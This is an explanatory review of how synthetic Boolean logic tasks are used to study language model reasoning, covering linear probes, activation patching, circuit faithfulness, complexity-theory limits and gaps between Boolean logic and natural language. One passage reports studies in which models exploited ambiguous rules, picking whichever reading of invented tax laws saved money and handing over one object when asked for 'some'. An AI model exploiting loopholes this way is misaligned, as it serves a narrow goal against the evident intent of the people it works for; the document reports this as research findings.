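# Synthetic Boolean logic tasks in the study of language model reasoning: their limits, and whether findings transfer to natural language and larger models

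## What is a synthetic Boolean logic task, and how is a model studied while it solves one?

A synthetic Boolean logic task is a set of small, computer-generated logic problems in which every quantity is either True or False. Researchers give these problems to language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and measure what happens inside the network as it produces an answer. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings. The program that generates a problem can also store the answer to every intermediate step, so researchers know in advance what a correct calculation must contain.

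The following expression comes from Chun, Polo and Chung's *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026):

`(True AND False) OR (True XOR True)`

It forms a tree. The four truth values are the leaves, each operator is an internal node that joins two branches, and two steps lead from the top to any leaf, so the tree has height 2. Evaluation starts at the bottom:

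- Node 1: True AND False gives False.
- Node 2: True XOR True gives False.
- Node 3, at the top: False OR False gives False.

| First input | Second input | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | False |
| True | False | False | True | True |
| False | True | False | True | True |
| False | False | False | False | False |

AND gives True only when both inputs are True, and OR gives True when at least one is. XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives True when the inputs differ. A tree of height h has 2^h − 1 internal nodes, so each of the 256 height-5 trees in Chun and colleagues' main analysis has 31 nodes to evaluate.

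Other studies give a model rules and facts, followed by a question, such as "A or B implies C. A is true. What is C?" Here C is true, because one true input is enough for "or". The prompt in *A Implies B* (Hong et al., 2024) also includes a distraction, a rule that D implies E and a fact about D, so the model has to work out which rule the question concerns before it can look for the relevant fact. The task also has a third possible answer, "undetermined", which is correct when A and B are both false, because the rule then doesn't determine C.

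In a satisfiability problem, the variables have no given values, and the task is to decide whether some choice of True and False makes the whole formula true. The formula (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂) is satisfiable because setting x₀ to True and the other two to False makes it true. No choice works for (x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y), since each bracket rules out a different one of the four combinations. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) used formulas with ten such brackets and up to five variables, which leaves at most 32 combinations to check.

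### Inside the model

Almost all the models in this research are transformers, the network design that current language models share. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. In the satisfiability task of Palumbo and colleagues, each parenthesis and each variable or negated variable is one token, so a formula of ten bracketed pairs of variables, with the colon that ends it, has 41 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (128 in the small model used for this task), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

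Each layer contains two sorts of component, attention heads and a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (for multi-layer perceptron). Both add something to the vector:

new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The running total for each token is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, stress this additive structure because it lets researchers split a computation into the contributions of separate components. (The sum ignores some rescaling between layers.)

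Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a "query" for the current token, and a "key" and a "value" for that token and each earlier one. The closer a token's key matches the query, the more weight its value receives, and the head adds the weighted mix of values to the current token's vector. In the example tree, a head at the bracket that closes `(True AND False)` could collect the two truth values and the operator there. An MLP transforms the vector at one position at a time, so it could combine those three items into the value of node 1. A real model may divide the work quite differently, and the research aims to find out how. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation. For a Boolean tree, the relevant logits are those of "True" and "False".

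One pass through the layers allows only a fixed amount of computation. Chain of thought gets around this limit by having the model write intermediate steps before its final answer, with each token becoming part of the input for the next. Chun and colleagues instructed their models to take the nodes in order and write one line with each node's expression and another with its result. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, a model with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then gave the right final answer on 254 of the 256 height-5 trees, or 99.2%. When it had to answer immediately, its accuracy was 59%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The fixed format also lets researchers take measurements at the same point in each step, at the colon just before the result, where the model must determine a value it has not yet written.

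### Reading a value with a linear probe

To test whether the vector at that first closing bracket contains the value of node 1, a researcher usually trains a linear probe, which is a simple classifier. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the name to work by Alain and Bengio in 2017. The researcher runs the model on many trees, saves the vector h from one layer at that bracket, and labels each vector with the correct value of node 1. Training then finds weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive when node 1 is True and negative when it is False. If the probe scores well on trees left out of the training, the value is linearly decodable from the vector.

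There are only 432 trees of height 2 (16 settings of the leaves times 27 choices of operators), and node 1 is True in exactly half of them, so guessing scores 50%. But a probe can score much higher on a value that the model has not computed. If a layer's vector holds a plain copy of the two leaves and the operator, which the model has not yet combined, a linear probe can count the Trues and compare the count with a threshold that depends on the operator: two for AND, one for OR and XOR. This gets 11 of the 12 combinations right, or 92%, failing only on True XOR True. On XOR nodes alone, the same method scores 75%, so XOR is a better test of whether the model has computed the value. Barez and colleagues describe the general problem that a probe may calculate a property from the vector instead of finding it there.

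Even when the value is in the vector, later layers may not use it. Once a model has worked out node 1, for example, it no longer needs the two leaves below, yet a probe may still read them easily. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on trials of another task where a model gave the wrong answer, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in a vision model that counts objects, some final-layer vectors allowed accurate decoding of the count but had no influence on the output, while some middle-layer vectors influenced the output although probes could barely read them. A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that no linear rule can extract.

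One remedy is amnesic probing, which deletes what the probe found by subtracting from each vector its component along the probe's direction w. Researchers then check whether the model's behaviour suffers. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the researchers who introduced the method found that a probe's accuracy does not always reflect how much the model relies on the information. To show that a model uses the information, a researcher therefore has to change something inside the model and observe the output.

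### Changing a value with activation patching

Activation patching does this with a second prompt. The researcher makes a counterfactual prompt by changing one relevant element of the original, here the second leaf:

`(True AND True) OR (True XOR True)`

Node 1 is now True and so is the answer, while node 2 stays as it was. Following the recipe that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) set out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the experiment runs like this:

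1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save its internal activations, the numbers that its components produce.
2. Run it on the original prompt, but overwrite one activation, say the layer-10 vector at the first closing bracket, with the saved one.
3. Compare the output with that of an undisturbed run on the original prompt.
4. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

If the answer moves from False towards True, the overwritten vector carried something that differs between the prompts and that later layers use. This is much stronger evidence for a finding about node 1 than a probe's score, but it is still specific to this pair of prompts. The experiment cannot locate node 2, because node 2 has the same value in both prompts. To locate it, the researcher must change a leaf on the right-hand side. The pair also would not have worked if node 2 had been True, because the OR at the top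 would have given True regardless of node 1.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying counterfactual activations into the original run tests whether the activations they replace are necessary for the original answer, while copying original activations into the counterfactual run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates inside the network. If either of two components can produce the answer (an OR gate), disrupting only one doesn't change the answer, and the researcher may wrongly dismiss both. If both components are needed (an AND gate), restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back.

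Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied patching to prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not". Changing B to True flips the answer from True to False. They measured how far each patch shifted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. Their findings describe only successful reasoning, because they kept only the pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly. These made up 75.4% of pairs for Qwen3-8B with the facts first, but only 35.1% for Mistral-7B.

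### Isolating a circuit

Patching one place at a time shows which locations matter. Researchers make a stronger claim when they identify a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components, with the connections between them, that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on the task. For the example tree, a circuit might consist of an early head that gathers the contents of each bracket, an MLP that evaluates them, and a late head that brings both results to the final token. To test whether the circuit is sufficient, researchers leave those components alone, replace everything outside them with activations from the counterfactual prompt, and check that the model still answers False.

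Faithfulness puts a number on this. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is a measure of performance, C is the circuit, "full" is the intact model and "empty" is the model with every component replaced. For the tree, m can be the logit of "False" minus the logit of "True". Here is an invented case. The intact model scores 4.0. With every component replaced, it favours the counterfactual answer and scores −3.0. With only the circuit intact it scores 2.6. Then f = (2.6 + 3.0) / (4.0 + 3.0) = 0.8, and the circuit recovers 80% of the performance. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used 80% as their threshold and looked for the smallest circuit that reached it.

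The figure depends heavily on how it is defined. Dividing 2.6 by 4.0, without the empty baseline, would have given 65% for the same circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that small, reasonable-looking changes in method often produce significantly different scores. A circuit can score above 1 if the components left out of it were pushing the model towards the wrong answer. A circuit with a good score may still leave much of the model's behaviour unexplained. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

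### Two kinds of model, and the problem of transfer

Researchers use the same methods to study models trained in very different ways. Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on only satisfiability formulas, 1.2 million of them. It reached 99.76% accuracy on new formulas, but high accuracy alone cannot rule out a shortcut, a rule that happens to work on the sampled problems without carrying out the logic. Chun and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used pretrained models, which had learned from large amounts of general text and received the logic problem only in a prompt. Hong and colleagues studied both kinds of model. Their three-layer models, trained only on the task, were almost perfect. With four or six worked examples in the prompt, the pretrained Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B wrote the correct proof about 83% and 70% of the time, respectively, on the easier "or"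 version.

The specialist is better at the puzzle, but the pretrained model is closer to the systems that people use, and a mechanism found in one need not exist in the other. This raises the questions of whether a mechanism found with symbols also operates when the same problem is written in ordinary language, and whether one found in a small model also operates in a much larger one. Chun and colleagues began to address the first question by rewriting their trees as prose about applicants for a loan-like scheme and tracking manifold capacity, a measure of separability that requires no trained probe. As for the second, the largest model in any of these logic experiments has 27 billion parameters, and Chun and colleagues list models of 70 billion or more among the cases still to test.

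## What does a fully controlled task make possible?

The program that writes a Boolean tree also computes every value inside it, so Chun and colleagues got 7,936 intermediate truth values from their 256 height-5 trees without labeling any by hand. Training a linear probe requires such labels. For an argument in prose, two careful readers may disagree about the intermediate conclusions. Xia, Atrey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?* that ambiguity also stops a program from checking a natural-language proof precisely.

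Balanced labels also give a probe's score a clear baseline. Palumbo and colleagues generated random satisfiability formulas, labelled each one with the standard solver Z3, and built a set with a million satisfiable and a million unsatisfiable formulas, so guessing scores 50%. Labels that are balanced overall can still be partly predictable from the operator. In a tree with random leaves and operators, an AND node is False three times in four and an OR node is True three times in four. A probe that uses only the operator therefore scores 75% on both, 50% on XOR and about 67% overall. A researcher who controls the generator can draw equal numbers of True and False nodes for each operator, which lowers that probe's score to 50%.

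Activation patching depends on prompts that differ in one element. Flipping one leaf of a height-5 tree keeps every other word in place and can change only the five nodes, out of 31, between that leaf and the top. The program can compute in advance which of the five will change, and select pairs in which only the lowest one changes. An equally small edit to a paragraph often changes its length, and may change what a reader would infer from the other sentences.

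Fixed output markers, such as the colon before each result in Chun and colleagues' format, identify the same step across different problems. Researchers can then pool activations from many trees at that step and compare the True cases with the False ones.

Researchers set the difficulty in the task generator, so they can change one kind of difficulty while holding another fixed. Xia and colleagues tested proofs of nine depths between 4 and 28 with expression complexity fixed, then varied the complexity with depth fixed at 7. When accuracy fell, they knew whether depth or complexity was responsible.

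A fully controlled task can supply practically unlimited fresh data. A satisfiability formula with ten brackets has 20 slots, and each can hold any of five variables or its negation, which allows up to 10²⁰ formulas. Even if formulas that differ only in the order of their brackets or variables are counted as one, more than 20 billion remain, while the training set contains 1.2 million. Palumbo and colleagues' network therefore cannot have reached 99.76% on new formulas by recalling stored answers.

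### A nearly complete explanation of a small network

Palumbo and colleagues used most of this control in a single study. Their two-layer transformer has one attention head in the first layer, four in the second, and 512 hidden neurons in an MLP. They concluded that it carries out a three-step algorithm:

1. **Parse.** In the first layer, the token for the second variable in each bracket attends mainly to itself and to the token before it. Its vector then holds the whole bracket, for example "x₀ or x₁".
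2. **Evaluate.** In the second layer, attention concentrates on those ten positions, and hidden neurons in the MLP test the formula against particular assignments of True and False to the five variables.
3. **Combine.** If any of these neurons is strongly active, the network outputs "satisfiable".

This brute-force method is equivalent to writing out all 32 rows of a truth table and looking for a True. The evidence for the second step came from the hidden neurons, only 34 of which had an appreciable effect on the answer. All 34 pushed the answer towards "satisfiable". The researchers could compute which of the 32 assignments satisfied each formula, so they could compare each neuron's activity with that list.

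Some neurons responded to several assignments, and some became less active when a particular assignment satisfied the formula. Palumbo and colleagues therefore tried two ways of describing the neurons. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of assignments and is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other gives each neuron a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about which assignments satisfy the formula, so it can represent exceptions.

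To judge the result, they proposed axioms that a mechanistic interpretation must meet. The interpretation is a short program whose steps correspond to successive parts of the network. An abstraction function, α, translates the network's vectors into the program's symbols, such as a list of brackets. A concretisation function, γ, translates symbols back into vectors. Each axiom then sets a condition that must hold on all but a fraction ε of inputs:

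- **Axiom 1, prefix equivalence:** the program, run from the start to step i, produces the same symbols as α reads from the network at that point.
- **Axiom 2, component equivalence:** step i produces the right symbols when it starts from those that α reads from the network just before.
- **Axiom 3, prefix replaceability:** the network's final answer stays the same when the program's first i steps, translated by γ, replace the network's first i parts.
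- **Axiom 4, component replaceability:** the answer stays the same when step i replaces only part i.

In symbols, Axiom 1 is

Pr[ αᵢ(network up to i, on x) = program up to i, on α₀(x) ] ≥ 1 − ε

where x is a random formula. Axioms 1 and 3 are necessary because small errors in separate steps can add up when the steps run in sequence. The table gives the failure rates, ε.

| Part of the network | Symbols differ (Axioms 1 and 2) | Final answer changes (Axioms 3 and 4) |
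|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Hidden neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Hidden neurons, simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Output step alone | 0.43% | 0.43% |

The researchers found no mismatches in 80,000 test formulas. The 0.004% they report is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. They counted "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same bracket, which is reasonable because order does not affect satisfiability. When order is counted, the failure rate is 85%.

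The descriptions are weakest on the hidden neurons. The decision trees predict the state of all 34 neurons correctly for about 82% of formulas, and the simple lists do so for about 69%. But the simple lists are better at preserving the final answer, so a researcher who checked only final answers would have preferred the description that is worse at predicting the neurons' states.

The good replacement scores also depend on boosting the active neurons. The researchers counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when they translated symbols back into vectors. Without this boost, the answer changed on 24.9% of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simple lists. So the strength of a neuron's activity probably matters, and a list of Trues and Falses doesn't record it.

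More generally, if the two translation functions can be arbitrarily complicated, they can do some of the computation that the program is supposed to explain, and the axioms may then fail to distinguish a correct explanation from a wrong one with the same outputs. The scores also depend on which internal values count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to an existing explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated values with the same later effects as equal, but for one component it failed on every input when they compared values rounded to one decimal place.

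Even with these reservations, the account is unusually full. It covers the path from input to answer, fits in a few lines of code, and has a measured error rate at every step.

### What circuit theory adds

A brute-force method works with five variables because there are only 32 assignments. With 20 variables there are more than a million, far too many for 512 neurons. Complexity theory studies this kind of growth and gives formal limits on what a transformer can compute as problems get longer.

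Theorists model the computation as a circuit of logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level work in parallel, so depth counts the steps that have to happen one after another. Transformers suit this treatment because they have a fixed number of layers, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains. A single circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a complexity class concerns a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Two classes matter here:

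- **TC⁰:** the depth stays constant as n grows. The number of gates is at most polynomial in n, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Gates can take any number of inputs, and the available types are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which gives True when more than half its inputs are True.
- **NC¹:** the depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of n. The number of gates is again polynomial, but each gate takes at most two inputs.

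A balanced Boolean tree with n leaves has log₂ n levels, so an NC¹ circuit can evaluate it level by level. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) uses such a tree to compute parity, which is whether the number of Trues is odd. A tree made entirely of XORs computes the parity of its leaves. TC⁰ circuits can also compute parity, because their majority gates let them count. But counting the Trues is not enough to evaluate a tree that mixes AND, OR and XOR.

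Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating Boolean formulas is complete for NC¹. This means NC¹ circuits can evaluate formulas of any shape, and every problem in NC¹ can be turned into a formula to evaluate. The second part holds because a circuit of two-input gates with depth c·log₂ n unfolds into a tree with at most nᶜ leaves, a polynomial number, and the tree's value is the circuit's output. If TC⁰ circuits could evaluate all formulas, they could therefore solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

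William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that TC⁰ circuits can reproduce one pass through a standard transformer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) says this holds when the number of layers is fixed, the context length is polynomial in n, and the model's numerical precision grows only logarithmically in n. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no such transformer can evaluate formulas of every length in one pass, regardless of its training.

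The bound is tighter for some models. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports that a transformer with constant precision and rounding after every arithmetic operation falls within AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity, so it follows without any unproved assumption that these transformers must fail on sufficiently long XOR trees.

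The separation of TC⁰ from NC¹ remains an assumption. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes it as widely believed but unproven, and *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) reports that nobody has an explicit lower bound against TC⁰ circuits beyond a small constant depth. AI systems have solved many related problems since then. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of October 7, and none of the titles refers to a proof of this separation.

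In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, writes that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. So the question was apparently still open in late November 2026, though it may be settled soon. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects a proof of P ≠ NP soon, but that alone would not settle TC⁰ versus NC¹.

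Chain of thought changes the bound because the number of passes can grow with the problem. To write the next line of a tree evaluation, the model only has to find two values already in its context and apply one operator. Together, the lines supply the depth that a single pass lacks. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that T written steps are enough for a fixed-depth transformer to simulate any circuit with T gates. A height-5 tree would need about 31 steps.

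These theorems don't explain a failure on a tree with 32 leaves, because they concern formulas of growing size. A height-5 tree has only five levels, while a model with 8 billion parameters usually has more than thirty layers. There are finitely many height-5 trees (about 2.7 × 10²⁴), so some circuit of fixed depth evaluates them all. Ministral's score of 59% without chain of thought must therefore be due to what it had learned, or to some practical limit that the theorems don't describe.

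The satisfiability network illustrates this. The general version of its task is at least as hard as deciding whether one point in a network of links can be reached from another, which is at least as hard as evaluating formulas. So, on the usual assumption, no fixed-depth transformer can solve it at every size in one pass. But the theory doesn't give the size at which single-pass accuracy will break down, and two layers were enough for five variables.

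### Boolean logic as a model organism

Xia and colleagues make the strongest case for these tasks. They compare Boolean reasoning to *C. elegans*, a roundworm that biologists study because its nervous system has only about 300 neurons. They think Boolean logic has a similarly simple structure but still contains the central difficulties of reasoning. Deciding whether a conclusion follows from a set of assumptions is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. Other logics build on Boolean logic, and a program can check every step of a proof.

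They tested this by training models to write proofs in a system with one connective, "implies" (→), and one rule, which lets you conclude B from A and A → B. The system has two axioms, A → (B → A) and (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)). Even the obvious step from p → q and q → r to p → r takes seven lines.

Their generator builds each proof backwards. It picks a random goal g and a random formula f, and makes f and f → g the new goals, since together they prove g. It repeats this until the proof is large enough, and the goals left over become the assumptions. In some of the training, the researchers also replaced the variables throughout a proof with random formulas. The proof then looks different but is still valid, which should push the model to learn its pattern.

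Two Llama 3 models were trained on 9,000 proofs of depths 7, 10 and 13, and GPT-4o, a much larger 2024 model, was given one to nine examples in its prompt. The table shows the share of valid proofs.

| Model | Depth 7 | Depth 10 | Depth 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, with substitution | 98% | 66% | 32% |
| Llama 8B, without substitution | 78% | 40% | 28% |
| Llama 1B, with substitution | 54% | 30% | 4% |
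| GPT-4o, examples only | 67% | 48% | 26% |

Substitution clearly helped the larger model on the shorter proofs. Each depth had 50 test proofs, so the gap between 32% and 28% is only two proofs and means little. The two Llama models scored about zero before this training. Xia and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of learning strict syntax from a few examples, so the comparison with GPT-4o partly tests familiarity with an odd notation.

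This weakens one of their arguments for the task, that a model that fails at Boolean logic is unlikely to manage more complex reasoning, because a model can fail because of the notation. Even if the argument held, success on Boolean proofs wouldn't show that a model can reason about anything else. Their results show that Boolean proof-writing is teachable and easy to grade. But they measured only the models' outputs, so the results don't show whether the mechanism behind the proofs resembles the one a model uses elsewhere.

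The comparison with the worm is weakest here. Biologists can learn about humans from *C. elegans* because the two share ancestors, and genes that control cell death in the worm have counterparts in people. A transformer trained only on satisfiability formulas shares a large language model's architecture but has not been trained on natural language, and even a pretrained model may handle a logic problem with methods it uses for nothing else.

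Researchers may have made analysis easy by choosing an unrepresentative problem. The satisfiability study gives this objection some force, because at least two features of the recovered algorithm depend on how the researchers set up the task. They fixed the number of variables at five to keep the analysis manageable, and this made brute force practical for the network. They also put the parentheses in the same places in every formula. When Palumbo and colleagues broke down the first layer's attention, they found that it depended mainly on token positions, along with a tendency to ignore parentheses. In English, the two halves of an "or" can be almost any distance apart, so a network that parsed by position would fail on prose.

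## What does Boolean logic leave out of reasoning in natural language?

An eligibility rule for a loan scheme, the setting Chun and colleagues chose for their prose trees, might require applicants to be "employed or a student and over 40". It isn't clear whether a 30-year-old with a job qualifies, because the age requirement may apply to everyone or only to students. The rule could mean "(employed or a student) and over 40" or "employed or (a student and over 40)".

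| E | S | O | (E or S) and O | E or (S and O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | True |
| True | True | False | **False** | **True** |
| True | False | True | True | True |
| True | False | False | **False** | **True** |
| False | True | True | True | True |
| False | True | False | False | False |
| False | False | True | False | False |
| False | False | False | False | False |

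The readings disagree in two of the eight cases, when E is true and O is false. If 30 of every 100 applicants have a job and are 40 or younger, the choice of reading changes the decision for those 30. Boolean tasks include the brackets, so each expression has only one reading. A height-5 tree has 32 leaves, which could be grouped in about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ ways without brackets, although some of these groupings are equivalent.

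Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models invented tax laws with this structure. In one, the rate depends on whether the client lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity. An unmarried New Yorker who has donated meets the condition if the brackets go around the first two parts, but not if they go around the last two. The researchers ran each case again with the two tax rates swapped, so a model that stuck to one reading would get the lower rate only half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B were the most likely to choose whichever reading saved money, which requires working out both readings.

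Newer models are good at finding ambiguity when told to look for it. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) planted three ambiguities in each business task and asked models to name three types. Of the types each model named, 88% were correct for GPT-5.1, 92% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 96% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without such a hint, models usually answer instead of asking what the user meant. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two open models had up to ten turns to discuss an ambiguous request with a simulated user. They tended to answer in the first turn, and often assumed the wrong meaning. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) describes the same gap between recognising an ambiguity and asking about it.

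Some ambiguities don't involve "and" or "or". "Every clerk read a form" can mean that each clerk read some form, possibly a different one for each, or that they all read the same form. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) found that models strongly preferred the first reading for sentences of this type, as people do.

### "Or" and "if"

"Lunch comes with soup or salad" normally means one of them, while "call a doctor if you have a fever or a rash" also covers people who have both. A Boolean task uses OR for the inclusive meaning and XOR for the exclusive one, so the model never has to infer which meaning is intended.

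The difficulty returns when a formula is turned into a story. *SATBench* (2025), a set of puzzles made from satisfiability formulas, renders one inclusive "or" as "Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz." If Carol does not perform in rock and Bob performs in jazz, the formula is true, but a reader who takes "either ... or" as exclusive would call the sentence false.

"Or" is also unusual when combined with words of possibility. From "John might clean his room or go to the lecture", many people conclude that he might clean his room and that he might go to the lecture. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) points out that standard logics of "might" don't support this conclusion, and that specialists still disagree about it.

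"If" departs further from its Boolean counterpart. In Boolean logic, "if p then q" is the material conditional, which is false only when p is true and q is false. Xia and colleagues define "implies" this way in their proofs. Holliday and colleagues write that philosophers, linguists and logicians almost universally reject the material conditional as an account of what "if" means in English.

One of their arguments uses a fair coin. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Ann flips it. "If Ann flips the coin, it will land heads" has a probability of 50%, however unlikely she is to flip it. But the material conditional is true whenever she doesn't flip the coin, so its probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%.

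The material conditional also supports inferences that nobody should accept:

- If you strike this match, it will light. So if you soak this match in water and strike it, it will light.
- If it's raining, it's not raining hard. So if it's raining hard, it's not raining.

Holliday and colleagues tested 29 models in 2024, and most rejected both patterns. A benchmark whose answers assume the material conditional would have counted those rejections as errors. This is a real risk, because *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the match inference as an example of a strict logical rule that models should follow.

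### Vague, general and uncertain statements

"Over 40" works well as a Boolean variable, but "on a low income" doesn't, because there is no exact income at which it stops being true. A programmer who turns it into a variable has to choose a cut-off that the phrase doesn't specify.

Words can also convey more than their literal meaning. Someone who asks for "some gold rings" expects more than one. Choi and colleagues told models to keep as many rings (or other objects) as possible while complying with such a request. Llama 3.1 70B gave exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, although in a separate multiple-choice test it always answered that the user wanted more than one.

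The sentence "Every applicant has a guarantor" covers any number of applicants, including people nobody has listed. Boolean logic can only express it as a series of statements joined by "and", one for each name on a fixed list.

"Must", "might" and "probably" express degrees of certainty that a truth value doesn't record. If A and B are both True, then A AND B is True, but "probably" doesn't combine this way. If Savir and Ashwin each have an independent 60% chance of being at a party, each will probably be there, but the chance that both will be is 36%.

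This example comes from *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), which tested 29 models on 14,320 yes/no questions, mostly with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions where the right answer was yes and its accuracy on questions where it was no. Only nine models scored above 50%, which is what a coin flip would get. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57%.

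An inference pattern that is valid in Boolean logic can fail when it involves "must". In Boolean logic, p follows from "p or q" and "not q". Suppose Fido is either inside or in the garden, and you don't know which. You can say that he is inside or else he must be in the garden, and you can deny that he must be in the garden, since he might be inside. But it doesn't follow that he is inside. Many of the models that Holliday and colleagues tested in 2024, including the GPT-4 family, accepted this inference. They rejected it when "it's not the case that he must be" was replaced with "he might not be", which means the same thing. The most likely explanation is that they were applying the Boolean pattern to an argument that only looked like it.

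Current models can do much better at this sort of problem if they reason before answering. In *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, Andrieu and Sileo (2026) wrote pairs of problems with the same premises and conclusion but different stated rules. In a simplified example, every object that exists now is registered in every possible situation, and the question is whether every object in every possible situation is registered. The answer is yes if the rule is that no new objects can appear. If new objects can appear, the answer is no, because they may be unregistered.

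A pair counted as correct only if the model answered both versions correctly. A strategy based only on the rule, not the formula, could get 50% of the 160 pairs right. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 25%, Claude Sonnet 5 65% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 4.4%. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 88.1% on the same prompts.

### Background knowledge

If A is to the left of B, then B is to the right of A. People know this without being told, but in a Boolean task the two statements are unrelated variables unless the prompt supplies a rule connecting them. Most everyday arguments rely on unstated facts of this kind, so a reasoner needs to use them to follow those arguments.

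The same knowledge can interfere when the question is only whether a conclusion follows. Psychologists have known since at least 1983 that people tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Language models show this content effect too. For *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi built 1,280 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) and held back 30% for testing. One valid but unbelievable example is "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats." The table shows the share of syllogisms that each of two models classified correctly.

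| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Believable | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid | Unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid | Believable | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid | Unbelievable | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

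Answering immediately, the two models were on average 35 and 21 percentage points more accurate when belief and logic agreed. Chain of thought cut these gaps to under 10 and under 2 points.

Even here, the answer key depends on the assumption that some canines exist. The argument about canines is valid in traditional logic, which includes this assumption. In modern predicate logic, "all canines are cats" is true even if there are no canines, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

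Researchers still treat content effects as an unsolved problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that used 960 syllogisms, balanced for validity and believability, and lowered a system's score if believability affected its answers. One entrant's paper, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), found a high content effect in the small model Qwen 3 4B. It also warned that the scoring was so sensitive that a small test set could lead to a heavy penalty for an accurate system with hardly any bias.

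### Relevance and changes of mind

Reasoning in natural language often requires ignoring irrelevant information. A tenant who wants to know whether she can keep a cat, for example, has to ignore almost all of her tenancy agreement. Synthetic tasks require little of this. A Boolean tree contains only the expression to evaluate, and Hong and colleagues' prompt adds only one irrelevant rule and one irrelevant fact. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), recent models translated items from a logic textbook into a formal language. Adding distractors lowered every model's pass rate, although the items themselves were no harder.

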